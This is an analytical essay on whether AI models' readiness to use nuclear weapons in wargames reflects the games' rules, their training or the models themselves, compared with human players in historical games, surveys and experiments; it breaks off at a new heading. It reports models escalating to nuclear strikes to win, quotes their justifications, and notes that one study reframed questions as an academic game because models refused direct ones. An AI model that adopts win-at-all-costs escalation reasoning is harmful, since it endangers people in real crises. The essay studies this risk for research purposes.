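Human wargamers have no more at stake than models do, so their games can test the claim that having nothing real at stake is enough to make players reckless. If the claim is true, people should use nuclear weapons about as often as models do in the same game, and at similar rates across different human games. The second prediction is easier to check because it requires only results from human games.

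Results from wargames with human players vary widely. Senior American officials in the 1960s generally refused to use nuclear weapons in games. A later group fought a simulated war deadlier than the Second World War. Members of the public playing online for points used nuclear weapons in nearly three out of four games.

### Officials who held back

Between 1958 and 1972, senior American officials and military officers played through invented crises against opponents with or without nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 of these games. The players generally decided against a nuclear attack. They discussed their decisions afterwards, which allowed Pauly to sort their reasons.

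Ludvik (2019) reports in *Article Review 120* that fear of retaliation came up in 12 games, the view that nuclear weapons were not militarily necessary in nine, and concern for America's reputation in eight. Players raised ethics in three games at most, and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

The most common reason for restraint was the threat of Soviet retaliation, even though it existed only in the scenario. This counts against the view that players who are safe have no reason to hold back. Some players also had experience of real nuclear crises, including McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, remarked that the crisis showed how realistic the games had been.

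Ludvik admires the study but doubts that every case of non-use needs explaining. The appendix describes one game only as the "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, in which NATO did not intervene, nobody would expect a nuclear strike. He also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. In a 1972 game, for example, the players doubted both that a nuclear war would stay limited and that it would achieve anything, but Pauly counted only the first doubt as their reason.

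The results of a game called DETEX are harder to dismiss because its designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as they could. The American players still did not see how using them would deter further attacks.

Ludvik takes the lack of moral argument to mean that these officials had no nuclear taboo. It could also mean that none of them wanted to use nuclear weapons, since people seldom argue aloud against something nobody in the room wants to do. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021) studies games played in the 1950s at RAND, the research institute where many American nuclear strategists worked. Many of RAND's staff had fled from or lived through the Second World War. In the games, social scientists held back from nuclear use, while mathematicians were quicker to launch. Both groups were equally safe while they played, so safety can't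 explain the difference.

### Proud Prophet

In June 1983, the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a large secret game simulating war with the Soviet Union. The political scientist Paul Bracken, who took part, later wrote that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs made decisions in the game themselves. By his account, half a billion people died in the game's first nuclear exchanges.

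Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) relays journalist William Langewiesche's account of a wargame that began with limited nuclear use. Both sides took care to spare the continental United States and European Russia, but the simulated death toll passed that of the Second World War while most of the fighting was still tactical. Neither side would consider surrender, and the players had become genuinely angry.

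The anger matters for the fear-based version of the stakes argument. People can evidently feel strongly in a game that can't hurt them, but they may not feel the fear that would restrain them. Lerner and Keltner found that anger leads people to accept more risk, which would predict escalation here.

The evidence for these details is limited. According to the US Army War College's War Room, the Defense Department has released the official report only with heavy redactions. Outsiders rely mainly on Bracken's book, Langewiesche's writing and a 2022 interview with the strategist Phillip Karber. Accounts written decades later may well give more space to the catastrophe than to the cautious decisions before it. Proud Prophet was also only one game, so it shows that officials can escalate all the way when nothing real is at stake, but not how often they would.

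### Playing for points

The best data on how often human players use nuclear weapons come from an online game called SIGNAL. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 three-player games. The players came from a Berkeley laboratory, Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a site where people do small tasks for money) and a convenience sample of people the researchers could easily reach.

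Three players each run an invented country on a map of hexagons, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Over five rounds, the players compete for the highest relative score, which depends on building towns, cities and bases, collecting resources, and losing as little territory as possible. Each round, players first place tokens to show where they might act and lay cards face down. They then choose which of those cards to play, in a random order, and finally collect income and pay for the upkeep of their population. They can bluff, and they can make and break alliances.

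In 209 games, the nuclear players had only high-yield weapons, which each permanently destroy six hexagons. In the other 216, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and another that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether these smaller weapons make nuclear use more likely.

They report the results as log odds, which can be turned back into a rate. For the games with only high-yield weapons, the log odds of nuclear use were 0.981, so

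p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.981)) ≈ 73%

The smaller weapons barely changed this. The figures imply that at least one player used a nuclear weapon in 310 of the 425 games across both groups. About 36% of nuclear-armed players were the first in their game to do so. Players with access to smaller weapons still used a high-yield one in about 69% of games, so most games went well beyond limited use.

Some of this could have been opportunism at the end, when nobody could retaliate. Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis without the final round, and their figures imply nuclear use in 269 games, or 63%. Of the 156 games that reached the last round without nuclear use, 41 (26%) had it in that round. If the risk had been the same in each of four earlier rounds, it would have been about 22% per round. This is approximate because some games were shorter than five rounds, but there is little sign of a last-minute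 rush like GPT-5.2's.

It is tempting to compare SIGNAL's 73% with the 95% in Payne's tournament and conclude that models are somewhat more warlike. But SIGNAL has two nuclear-armed players and five rounds, which gives about ten opportunities per game, while Payne's games averaged about 31 choices. If every opportunity carried the same independent risk, SIGNAL's rate over 31 opportunities would be

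1 − (1 − 0.73)^(31/10) ≈ 98%

The difference in game length could account for the entire gap between 73% and 95%. This doesn't show that people are as aggressive as models, because a round of SIGNAL is not equivalent to a turn in the tournament.

### Why safe players behaved so differently

| Human game | Players | Nuclear use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pauly's archive, 1958–1972 | Senior American officials and officers, 26 games | Players generally decided against it |
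| Proud Prophet, 1983 | American officials and officers, one game | Limited strikes, then a far larger exchange, by participants' accounts |
| SIGNAL | Members of the public and laboratory volunteers, 425 games | 73% of games, or 63% without the last round |

Having nothing real at stake is not enough to make people escalate. It might still make escalation easier, with something else determining whether it happens.

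Results may differ between games because the players differ. Ludvik reports Pauly's finding that officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. This comparison is useful because the two groups' games differed less from each other than the games in Pauly's archive differ from SIGNAL. The finding also fits Panda and Reddie's view that experienced players bring something that novices lack.

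SIGNAL gives this explanation only weak support. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use a weapon first, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Having worked in national security made no clear difference. But few of SIGNAL's players were probably much like the officials in Pauly's archive. They also played alone, whereas an official in a seminar game has to persuade colleagues before acting.

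Playing in front of colleagues also gives officials something real at stake. An officer who destroys Moscow in a game still has to work with the people who watched, whereas a Mechanical Turk worker is anonymous and will probably never meet the other players again. Concern for their careers could make officials cautious even if they feel no fear of nuclear war during the game, or more aggressive if the people watching admire toughness.

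The scoring is probably at least as important. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), Reddie argues that people answering a survey have no "skin in the game", and that players who have been told how to win are more likely to show how they would really respond. Win conditions give people a reason to take their choices seriously, but a SIGNAL player can win on a ruined map as long as the others are worse off, which a real president could not count as success.

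The designers' purpose matters too, as Tecott pointed out. *Confronting Armageddon*, a report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), describes 15 games about a war between the United States and China in 2028. The players, who had expertise in the region, military operations or nuclear strategy, acted as operational commanders and could recommend nuclear use or a negotiated settlement. The designers minimised political factors to study military ones. They did not try to estimate how likely nuclear use would be, so counting the nuclear strikes in these games would not give a valid rate.

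Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in war since 1945, and points to the political difficulty of using them. A commander in a game can recommend a strike to save an invasion force, but a real leader would also have to face allies, voters and a cabinet, most of whom are missing from the game.

We can now put some real numbers into the first section's sum, but they don't settle it. If people playing Payne's tournament behaved like SIGNAL's players, their rate would be about 73%, even before allowing for the longer games. Most of the gap between the models and real leaders would then come from the move from reality to a game. If people played like the officials in Pauly's archive, nearly all of the gap would come from replacing humans with models. Someone would have to run the tournament with human players to find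 out which estimate is closer.

### What people say in surveys

Many people support nuclear use in surveys, even with no opponent to beat and no score to win. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) asked Americans about a terrorist group building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the researchers varied how likely each was to work.

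When the nuclear and conventional strikes each had a 90% chance of success, only about one in five respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. Most respondents therefore seemed to treat nuclear weapons as undesirable but not forbidden. However, the targets were terrorists who could not retaliate with a Soviet-sized arsenal, so the most common reason for restraint in Pauly's games was largely absent.

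In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) described to survey respondents a war in which a nuclear attack on an Iranian city could save about 20,000 American soldiers from dying in a ground campaign. About 56% preferred the nuclear attack when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still did when it would kill two million. If a language model gave these answers, people would say it didn't understand the stakes.

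Reddie and Goldblum also gave 208 people a survey based on situations from SIGNAL: a rival building a military base nearby, a cyber attack from an unknown source, and a nuclear threat. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked. About 33% of those with only high-yield nuclear weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with about 64% of those who also had smaller ones. But only about 9% and 15%, respectively, ranked a nuclear option first.

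Measured support for nuclear use therefore depends heavily on how the researchers count it. A third of the first group "supported nuclear use" in the sense that they included it on their list, but fewer than one in ten preferred it to every other option. The smaller weapons roughly doubled support in the survey but made almost no difference to nuclear use in the game. One possible reason is that survey respondents with smaller weapons could tick three nuclear options, while the others could tick only one. Another is that an opponent can hit back in a game but not in a survey.

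Surveys like these have become a standard tool. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes a second wave of research on nuclear non-use that focuses more on new methods than on new theories. This research uses survey experiments, wargames and virtual-reality crises to test moral explanations against practical ones. The Belfer Center's announcement of Pauly's seminar, *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, raises the obvious objection that the public doesn't decide whether to launch, and his comparison with the Stanford students suggests that this matters.

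### When the consequences become real

To learn how real stakes change decisions, researchers can't just compare one game with another. They must compare the choices people make hypothetically with the ones they make when the same choice has real consequences. The difference is called hypothetical bias. Economists and psychologists have studied it at length, but with stakes far smaller than those of a nuclear crisis.

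*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that compared different levels of payment for performance, including none. The most common result was no change in average performance, although payment usually made people's results less varied. Payment helped most on tasks where more effort improves performance, such as judging or remembering things. Real money also tended to make people less generous and less willing to take risks.

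That last finding is the relevant one for wargames. People lose nothing by being generous or daring with imaginary money, and they may use their answers to present themselves as they would like to be. A wargame player can likewise look resolute without risking anything. This evidence suggests that real stakes would make at least some players more cautious.

Holt and Laury (2002) offered people a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, then multiplied the prizes by 20 or more. People became markedly more cautious as real prizes grew, but multiplying imaginary prizes made almost no difference. If players treat deaths in a wargame like imaginary prizes, they may not be much more cautious in a scenario with a hundred million casualties than in one with ten million. But the real prizes were a few hundred dollars at most, and only the participants themselves could gain or lose.

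Bostyn and colleagues (2018) studied harm to others in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Some participants sat in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The researchers told them that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal electric shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse actually received a shock. Other participants only read about the situation and said what they would do.

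About 84% of the people facing the mice pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who imagined the choice. People in this small test were therefore more willing to hurt one animal to spare five when the harm seemed real, so believing that consequences are real doesn't always make people hold back. Their answers to a set of written moral dilemmas also did little to predict who would press the button.

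This is not evidence that real leaders would be more willing to launch. The participants knew exactly what the button did and risked nothing except a guilty conscience, since the mice could not retaliate. A president considering a strike has to guess whether it will end the war or widen it, and might die if the guess is wrong.

Nobody can directly test whether wargame players would make the same choices in a real nuclear crisis, because the experiment would put a country at risk. The experiments on money and mice support the modest claim that imagined choices are an unreliable guide to real ones and that the error can go in either direction, but they can't be used to correct a wargame's rate of nuclear use.

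### Experts and models in the same crisis

The difference between humans and models at equal stakes is easier to measure. *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, put both through the same fictional crisis. The 2024 conference version covers 107 national security experts in 21 teams, and a later version from the same year covers 214 in 48 teams. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and, in the later version, GPT-4o. All three are several generations old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

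The crisis takes place in 2026, when many small Chinese militia vessels surround an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the president. Their first task is to set the rules for opening fire, including whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, they learn that the president used the weapon automatically and that it misfired, killing members of the Chinese militia. They then plan a response to a China that wants either to escalate or to keep the status quo. Their choices in the first move do not affect the second.

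The two moves offer 21 actions, from diplomacy and economic incentives to an invasion, but none is the use of nuclear weapons. The study can therefore show whether models and experts respond similarly to a dangerous crisis, but not whether they have the same threshold for using nuclear weapons.

In the later version, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This does not show that the rates were equal. The two newer models differed from the experts on more actions, but three models are too few to establish a trend. China's attitude affected the choices of the experts and all three models, while the crew's level of training with the new weapon had little effect on the choices of the experts or the two newer models.

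The models were less aggressive than the experts on some choices. In the first move, all three were more likely to choose "hold fire unless fired upon". GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets, as long as a human decided when to fire. In the second move, all the models tended to choose increasing defence production.

The conclusion changed when Lamparth and colleagues doubled the number of experts. In the conference version, they wrote that the models were more likely than humans to escalate in the first move, and that GPT-3.5 stood out for choosing to have the weapon fire automatically. With 48 teams, they found that models might escalate by using the new weapon but also avoided shooting first. Many people have cited this study as proof that AI is more aggressive than human experts, but the fuller data support that claim less well than the earlier data did.

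The measure of aggression is also broad. Lamparth and colleagues subtract the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones, and they count gathering intelligence, raising defence production and "preserve status quo/deter" as aggressive. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with each other. Even so, a cautious team that gathered intelligence before acting would score as more aggressive.

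By this measure, most human teams were aggressive too. Of the teams that took aggressive actions in the first move, 94% did so again in the second. Of those that took de-escalatory actions first, 65% took aggressive ones in the second move. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100% and 86%. Human teams that began cautiously were therefore more likely than GPT-4o to stay cautious, although the human estimates are uncertain by up to 15 percentage points.

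The president gave players three priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. Lamparth and colleagues ran the models with and without these. Adding the priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels, by about 17 percentage points in the conference version of the paper, and made GPT-4 less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire. The priorities therefore increased escalation even though they included avoiding it, perhaps because protecting American lives came first. The experts always had the priorities, so nobody knows whether they would have reacted in the same way.

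Telling the models each simulated player's age, gender and career had no detectable effect on their choices. Even describing everyone on the team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. Among humans, who is playing can matter a great deal, as the examples of the Stanford students and RAND's mathematicians suggest. A model that chooses the same policy for pacifists and sociopaths is no guide to how a particular cabinet would behave.

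The simulated discussions were also poor. A single model wrote the whole conversation for a team of six, and its characters made short speeches and rarely disagreed. This "farcical harmony" persisted even when the instructions said that players had to argue their way to agreement. Longer conversations led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than them.

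Lamparth and colleagues asked the models to simulate a team of humans accurately, whereas Payne asked models to play a leader and win. The Lamparth results therefore partly measure how well the models predicted people. A model could be bad at predicting experts and still give restrained advice when asked for its own recommendation.

Newer work has used much stronger models but has not repeated the comparison. In January 2026, the Heritage Foundation (2026) published simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, based on a human tabletop exercise called Azure Dragon. It ran each scenario 100 times and varied assumptions such as how united the allies were and how much risk leaders would accept. But the model's instructions included material from the human exercise about what the players did, so any resemblance between its choices and theirs could come from that material.

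## Whether the rules, the training or the model produce the escalation

Human players who were equally safe behaved very differently, and whatever caused that may also explain some of what models do. The rules of a game may reward nuclear use, so that anyone trying to win would escalate. Models may also have picked up a readiness to escalate from their training, or some models may be more inclined to escalate than others.

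These explanations overlap, because much of the difference between models comes from training, but they predict different results. If the rules cause the escalation, changing them should make every model escalate less. If the training texts cause it, most models should escalate, since they learn from much the same texts. If a particular model's disposition causes it, that model should also escalate in other games.

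### What the tournament rewarded

Every option in Payne's tournament has a hidden number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Once both sides have moved, the side with the higher number gains territory in proportion to the difference. A lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Otherwise, the side ahead at the deadline or after turn 40 wins.

The numbers rise steeply at the nuclear end, from 100 for all-out conventional war to 450 for a limited nuclear strike. The gap between two sides fighting conventionally can never exceed 100, but it is 350 when one side launches a limited nuclear strike and the other an all-out conventional attack. In Claude's game against itself, one copy was almost 4 points behind on turn 5. Two turns later, it threatened the other's cities (850) while the other made a lesser nuclear threat (350). The copy that had been behind won on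 that turn, after a swing of nearly 9 points.

When both sides in the game make a limited nuclear strike, each loses about 23% of its conventional forces that turn. If both choose strategic nuclear war at once, the game ends. The published rules attach no other penalty to destroying a city, so a player who wins by destroying the opponent's capital does as well as one who wins through sanctions.

Another rule counts threats against cities as no stronger than an ordinary nuclear threat until somebody has used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne wanted to preserve Kahn's firebreak by making the first use of a nuclear weapon the decisive step. But the rule also gives a player who wants to threaten cities a reason to use a tactical weapon first. It is unclear whether this incentive affected the models' choices.

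The rules also help explain why no model ever conceded anything. Every concession has a negative value, so a side that concedes loses ground to any opponent that doesn't concede more. A player can propose a ceasefire, but a ceasefire cannot end the game. A player who understood the rules would never use the eight conciliatory options, however much they wanted peace.

The incentive is strongest on the last turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a side is 1 point behind, and that each point of difference between the two moves shifts the balance by 0.005. Its final balance is then

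−1 + 0.005 × (its move − the opponent's move)

| Its last move | If the opponent makes a major conventional attack (80) | If the opponent makes a limited nuclear strike (450) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All-out conventional war (100) | −0.9, loses | −2.75, loses |
| Limited nuclear strike (450) | +0.85, wins | −1, loses |

The conventional move loses whatever the opponent does, while the nuclear move wins if the opponent plays the conventional one. A player who cares only about winning should therefore choose the nuclear move, even if it is unlikely to work. Lost troops don't matter, because there is no next turn in which to use them.

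Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the rules deduct 0.6 points for using a nuclear weapon. A strike then makes sense only if the chance that the opponent will not use nuclear weapons is above 60%. If the deduction is more than 1 point, a strike never makes sense. Payne's rules deduct nothing. GPT-5.2 reasoned in line with those rules before its last-turn strike in the contest over minerals, writing that "there is no future turn to recover". A human player might well have done the same. SIGNAL also had its players compete for a relative score, and they used nuclear weapons in most of its games.

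### What the players read

The text of the scenarios also pushes players toward escalation. In the first-strike scenario, players read that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In the contest over minerals, "there is no partial victory, winner takes all". Every scenario describes the consequences of failure, but only the standoff over territory adds that a miscalculation involving nuclear weapons could be catastrophic.

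The scenario about a plot to overthrow the government goes further. In it, the models read that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. This is a poor test of whether a model has absorbed the taboo, because it gives the model an argument for setting the taboo aside. However, the models also used nuclear weapons in scenarios that never mention the taboo, so that argument can't explain the overall result.

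Some of the reasoning that Payne credits to the models came from their instructions. He finds the idea that an opportunity might not come again in every game about a shift in world power, and counts it as support for a theory about rising powers. But in one of these games Claude was repeating its briefing when it wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

Payne also made one side the aggressor in every game and told it to press for advantage. That side suffered 34 of the tournament's 46 accidents. Payne attributes the imbalance to the aggressor making more of the nuclear-level moves that can trigger accidents. Each model played both sides, so the models' own tendencies are unlikely to explain the imbalance. The aggressor role may explain it, but that side also had the larger nuclear arsenal.

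Still, the text did not dictate what the models did. Playing against Gemini in the first-strike scenario, Claude opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Its stated reasons were that the intelligence was uncertain and that acting on it might start the war it was meant to prevent. Claude then built up pressure gradually and won. Gemini ordered its strategic nuclear war in the same scenario, playing against GPT-5.2.

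Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of alarming text more directly in their August 2026 benchmark. Two international relations experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios, and the researchers gave each to eight models with and without added text in which the state's survival was in danger and a strategic nuclear strike was raised as a possible response. With the added text, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, a Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change. When the text raised a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

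Alarming text can therefore make some models more willing to choose nuclear options, but these effects are small compared with the rates in Payne's tournament. The benchmark has no opponent, score or deadline, which makes it more likely that the contest itself caused most of the escalation in the tournament. However, Payne's scenarios also emphasized the threat more than the couple of sentences added to the benchmark did.

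### Taking the contest away

League and Dawson found that changing the players' goals could turn a restrained game into a nuclear one. In their first trial, the models playing Red and Blue set their own agendas in a military crisis over the border. They avoided war over several turns, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, expecting that this might lead to escalation. Both sides again found ways out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations.

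In the third trial, they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its terms. "And boy, did that get nukes flying," they write. They suggest that escalation in AI games may come from the objectives players receive rather than the models' dispositions.

This idea is promising but has very little data behind it. League and Dawson had "just a few runs each" and say these cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players started without specified goals, and they could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

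Red used nuclear weapons in the third trial without a menu to suggest them, but a menu might still encourage escalation by presenting nuclear options to a player who would not have thought of them. Jensen and colleagues tested for a similar effect by repeating a sample of their benchmark questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the benchmark's subjects, they proposed 40 alternatives, usually a combination of the listed options or one of them with conditions attached, and only one had a nuclear element. The fixed options seem to leave out some diplomacy, but there is no sign that they account for most of the nuclear answers.

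*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that had neither a deadline nor a winner. In each run, copies of one model played the kind of 14-day game described earlier, with eight countries and 27 possible actions, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers scored every action for how escalatory it was, but never showed the players the scores. They ran the game ten times for each of five models in three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyber attack.

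Even from a neutral start, all the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. They kept building up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. But nuclear attacks were a tiny share of most models' actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and for GPT-3.5 they made up 0.21% of actions in the neutral situation.

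Because eight countries each took several actions a day, that 0.21% amounts to an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per simulation. So a model can use nuclear weapons without a score to maximize or a deadline to meet. But the countries did have goals, some of which conflicted, and Rivera and colleagues say they did not adequately study how models behave without conflicting goals. The models tested are also several generations old.

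A later study suggests that this kind of escalation is fairly easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* used a smaller model without safety training, which the researchers chose because they expected it to escalate more often. Two changes that required little expertise produced promising reductions in escalation. However, the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals, so the calmer players may just have pursued those goals less hard.

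### The same rules with different players

The tournament's rules were not enough on their own to cause escalation, because one pair of models did not escalate. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling (announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration). One copy lost territory slowly throughout and finished 0.48 points behind. Its stated goal early on was to protect its alliances while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant".

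Other pairs played the same scenario very differently. The game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland and ended after 19 turns.

The losing copy of GPT-5.2 had information that the game would end by turn 40, so on that turn it was in much the same position as the player in the worked example. It didn't launch a nuclear strike, though one might have won it the game. Claude also reached turn 40 in a game against GPT-5.2, about a shift in world power. It called its own position catastrophic and signalled that it would deploy tactical nuclear weapons, but then threatened GPT-5.2's cities instead. The text of the minerals scenario states that the side with more territory at the end wins, but the text of these two scenarios doesn't. GPT-5.2 may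 therefore have failed to infer what it could gain, but Claude's scenario gave it no more basis for that inference.

GPT-5.2 played itself only once, and that game had no deadline. The averages for the whole tournament show how much difference a deadline made.

| Average move on the ladder | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |
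| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's average move was less than half as forceful as the other models'. In the games with deadlines, all three models' averages were within 20 points of each other. The choice of model therefore affected average forcefulness much more without deadlines than with them. Payne changed the stories along with the deadlines, so the deadlines may not explain all of this difference.

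### What models learned in training

A language model's training has two main stages. The model first learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing. Its developers then adjust its behaviour, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. People have attributed models' escalation to the first stage and their restraint to the second.

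Panda and Reddie consider the texts that models are trained on a plausible explanation for the escalation. The classic works of nuclear strategy, by writers such as Kahn and Schelling, are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to live with a defeat. A model would also learn from the exaggerated threats that governments make in public, but not from the doubts that officials mostly express in private. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about tolerating defeat. Rivera and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing.

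One of the five models in their own study, GPT-4-Base, had been through the first stage of training but not the second. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of its actions, or roughly 20 per simulation, and the stated reason for one was "We have it! Let's use it." The finished GPT-4 launched none. This difference fits the view that training on text alone leaves a model ready to use nuclear weapons and that later training suppresses that tendency.

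But a model that has never learned to follow instructions also plays erratically. A player choosing at random from 27 actions would pick each one about 3.7% of the time, so some of those attacks may have been close to random. Training on Kahn and Schelling's texts also can't easily explain why models differ so much. If it led all of them to escalate, something else must have kept GPT-5.2 from escalating for 40 turns.

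Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that only imminent defeat could overcome. People who rate answers tend to prefer diplomatic ones, so a model might come to treat avoiding escalation as good in itself, even when this means losing. Payne uses this idea to explain restraint, although Panda and Reddie describe it as a hypothesis about how RLHF produces "perverse escalation-happy patterns". Payne also says that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm his explanation, because the training details are secret. RLHF in general isn't enough to make a model restrained, since nearly all commercial chatbots go through something like it, including the ones that escalated freely.

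The best evidence that the texts matter comes from Touchent's August 2026 study, in which the language of the prompt affected whether some models launched a nuclear weapon. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. When their side was level or ahead, three Claude models together launched 52 times in 180 English runs and 5 times in 180 Japanese runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs when it was ahead, but it launched every time in both languages when the sides were level. The rules and the objective were the same in every language, so neither explains these differences.

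Touchent suggests that Japanese writing on nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims. Japanese adds a prefix meaning "irradiated by the bomb" to ordinary words such as "piano" and "streetcar", and some of these terms have Wikipedia articles with no English equivalent. A model reasoning in Japanese might draw on those associations.

The French results make it harder to believe that this is the full explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in French when it was ahead, just as in Japanese, although France has never suffered a nuclear attack and has nuclear weapons of its own. In French, Sonnet tended to call the strike disproportionate, while in Japanese it more often mentioned the human cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, launched in every French run. No model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki in any language. Language clearly mattered for some models, but it isn't clear that memories of the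 bombings were the reason.

Touchent also found that a small change to the prompt can change a model's choice. When Sonnet's side was comfortably ahead, adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised its launch rate on the English prompt from 40% to 93%. The instruction didn't mention nuclear weapons, winning or the opponent.

### The same model in different tests

Three of the models Touchent tested were also in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Both studies asked for a single decision, so the difference in their results can't be due to the length of the game.

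| Model | Launched in Touchent's English runs when losing, level and ahead | Recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100%, 100% | Under 2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100%, 83%, 100% | Under 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100%, 100%, 53% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons depended on the set-up, so no single number can describe it. It almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark but always launched in Touchent's study. Touchent told the models to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. In the benchmark, models advised real countries in situations with no winner. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

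GPT-5.2's results also count against Payne's idea of a threshold that only imminent defeat can overcome. The model launched in all 30 English runs in which its side was already winning comfortably. It seems instead to have been following an instruction to win by the surest available route. The threshold might still exist when the opponent can retaliate, as opponents could in the tournament.

Yet models also differed widely when the set-up stayed the same. When their side was losing, Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 10% of Touchent's English runs and GPT-5.2 launched in 100%. Because both models played under the same rules, the rules alone can't explain this difference.

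Differences between models don't carry over reliably from one study to another. In the tournament, Claude was the most likely to cross the tactical threshold and GPT-5.2 the least likely. In Touchent's study, the Claude models were the most restrained and GPT-5.2 was among the least restrained. Touchent's study used newer versions of Claude, which may explain why Claude's ranking changed, but both studies used the same GPT-5.2 model.

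On the benchmark's escalation questions, 27 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ran from 8% for ERNIE, another Chinese model, to 23% for GLM. The share varied more by the country being advised than by model. Averaged across the models, it was about 10% when they advised the United States and 31% when they advised North Korea. Jensen and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample they read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

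Chance also affects the results. DeepSeek chose nuclear options more often than most models, but 78% of those answers came from questions to which it also gave a non-nuclear answer in another run, so its apparent hawkishness is partly inconsistency. A model's stance on escalation is also a poor predictor of its answers to other nuclear questions. Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did.

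The evidence therefore best supports the view that escalation depends on the combination of the wargame's set-up and the model. Giving models an objective and a way to win can lead them to use nuclear weapons when they would otherwise rarely recommend it, but some models remain restrained even then. The training texts may help explain why models escalate so readily, although nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical models on different writing about nuclear strategy.

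Even if the games caused the models to escalate, the results are still worrying. Rivera and colleagues expect that armed forces using these models would also give them goals and background. A government in a border crisis is quite likely to ask its advisers how to settle the dispute on its own terms, and that same instruction led to the use of nuclear weapons in League and Dawson's third trial.

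## Whether AI models respond to stakes they are told about

A model may choose differently when the text describes a greater loss, even though a fictional war cannot hurt it. If it does, it has some grasp of the stakes. Researchers have tested this mainly with money, tokens and short invented crises. Larger sums usually make models more cautious, while describing a situation as a loss often makes them take more risks.

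### Gains, losses and lives

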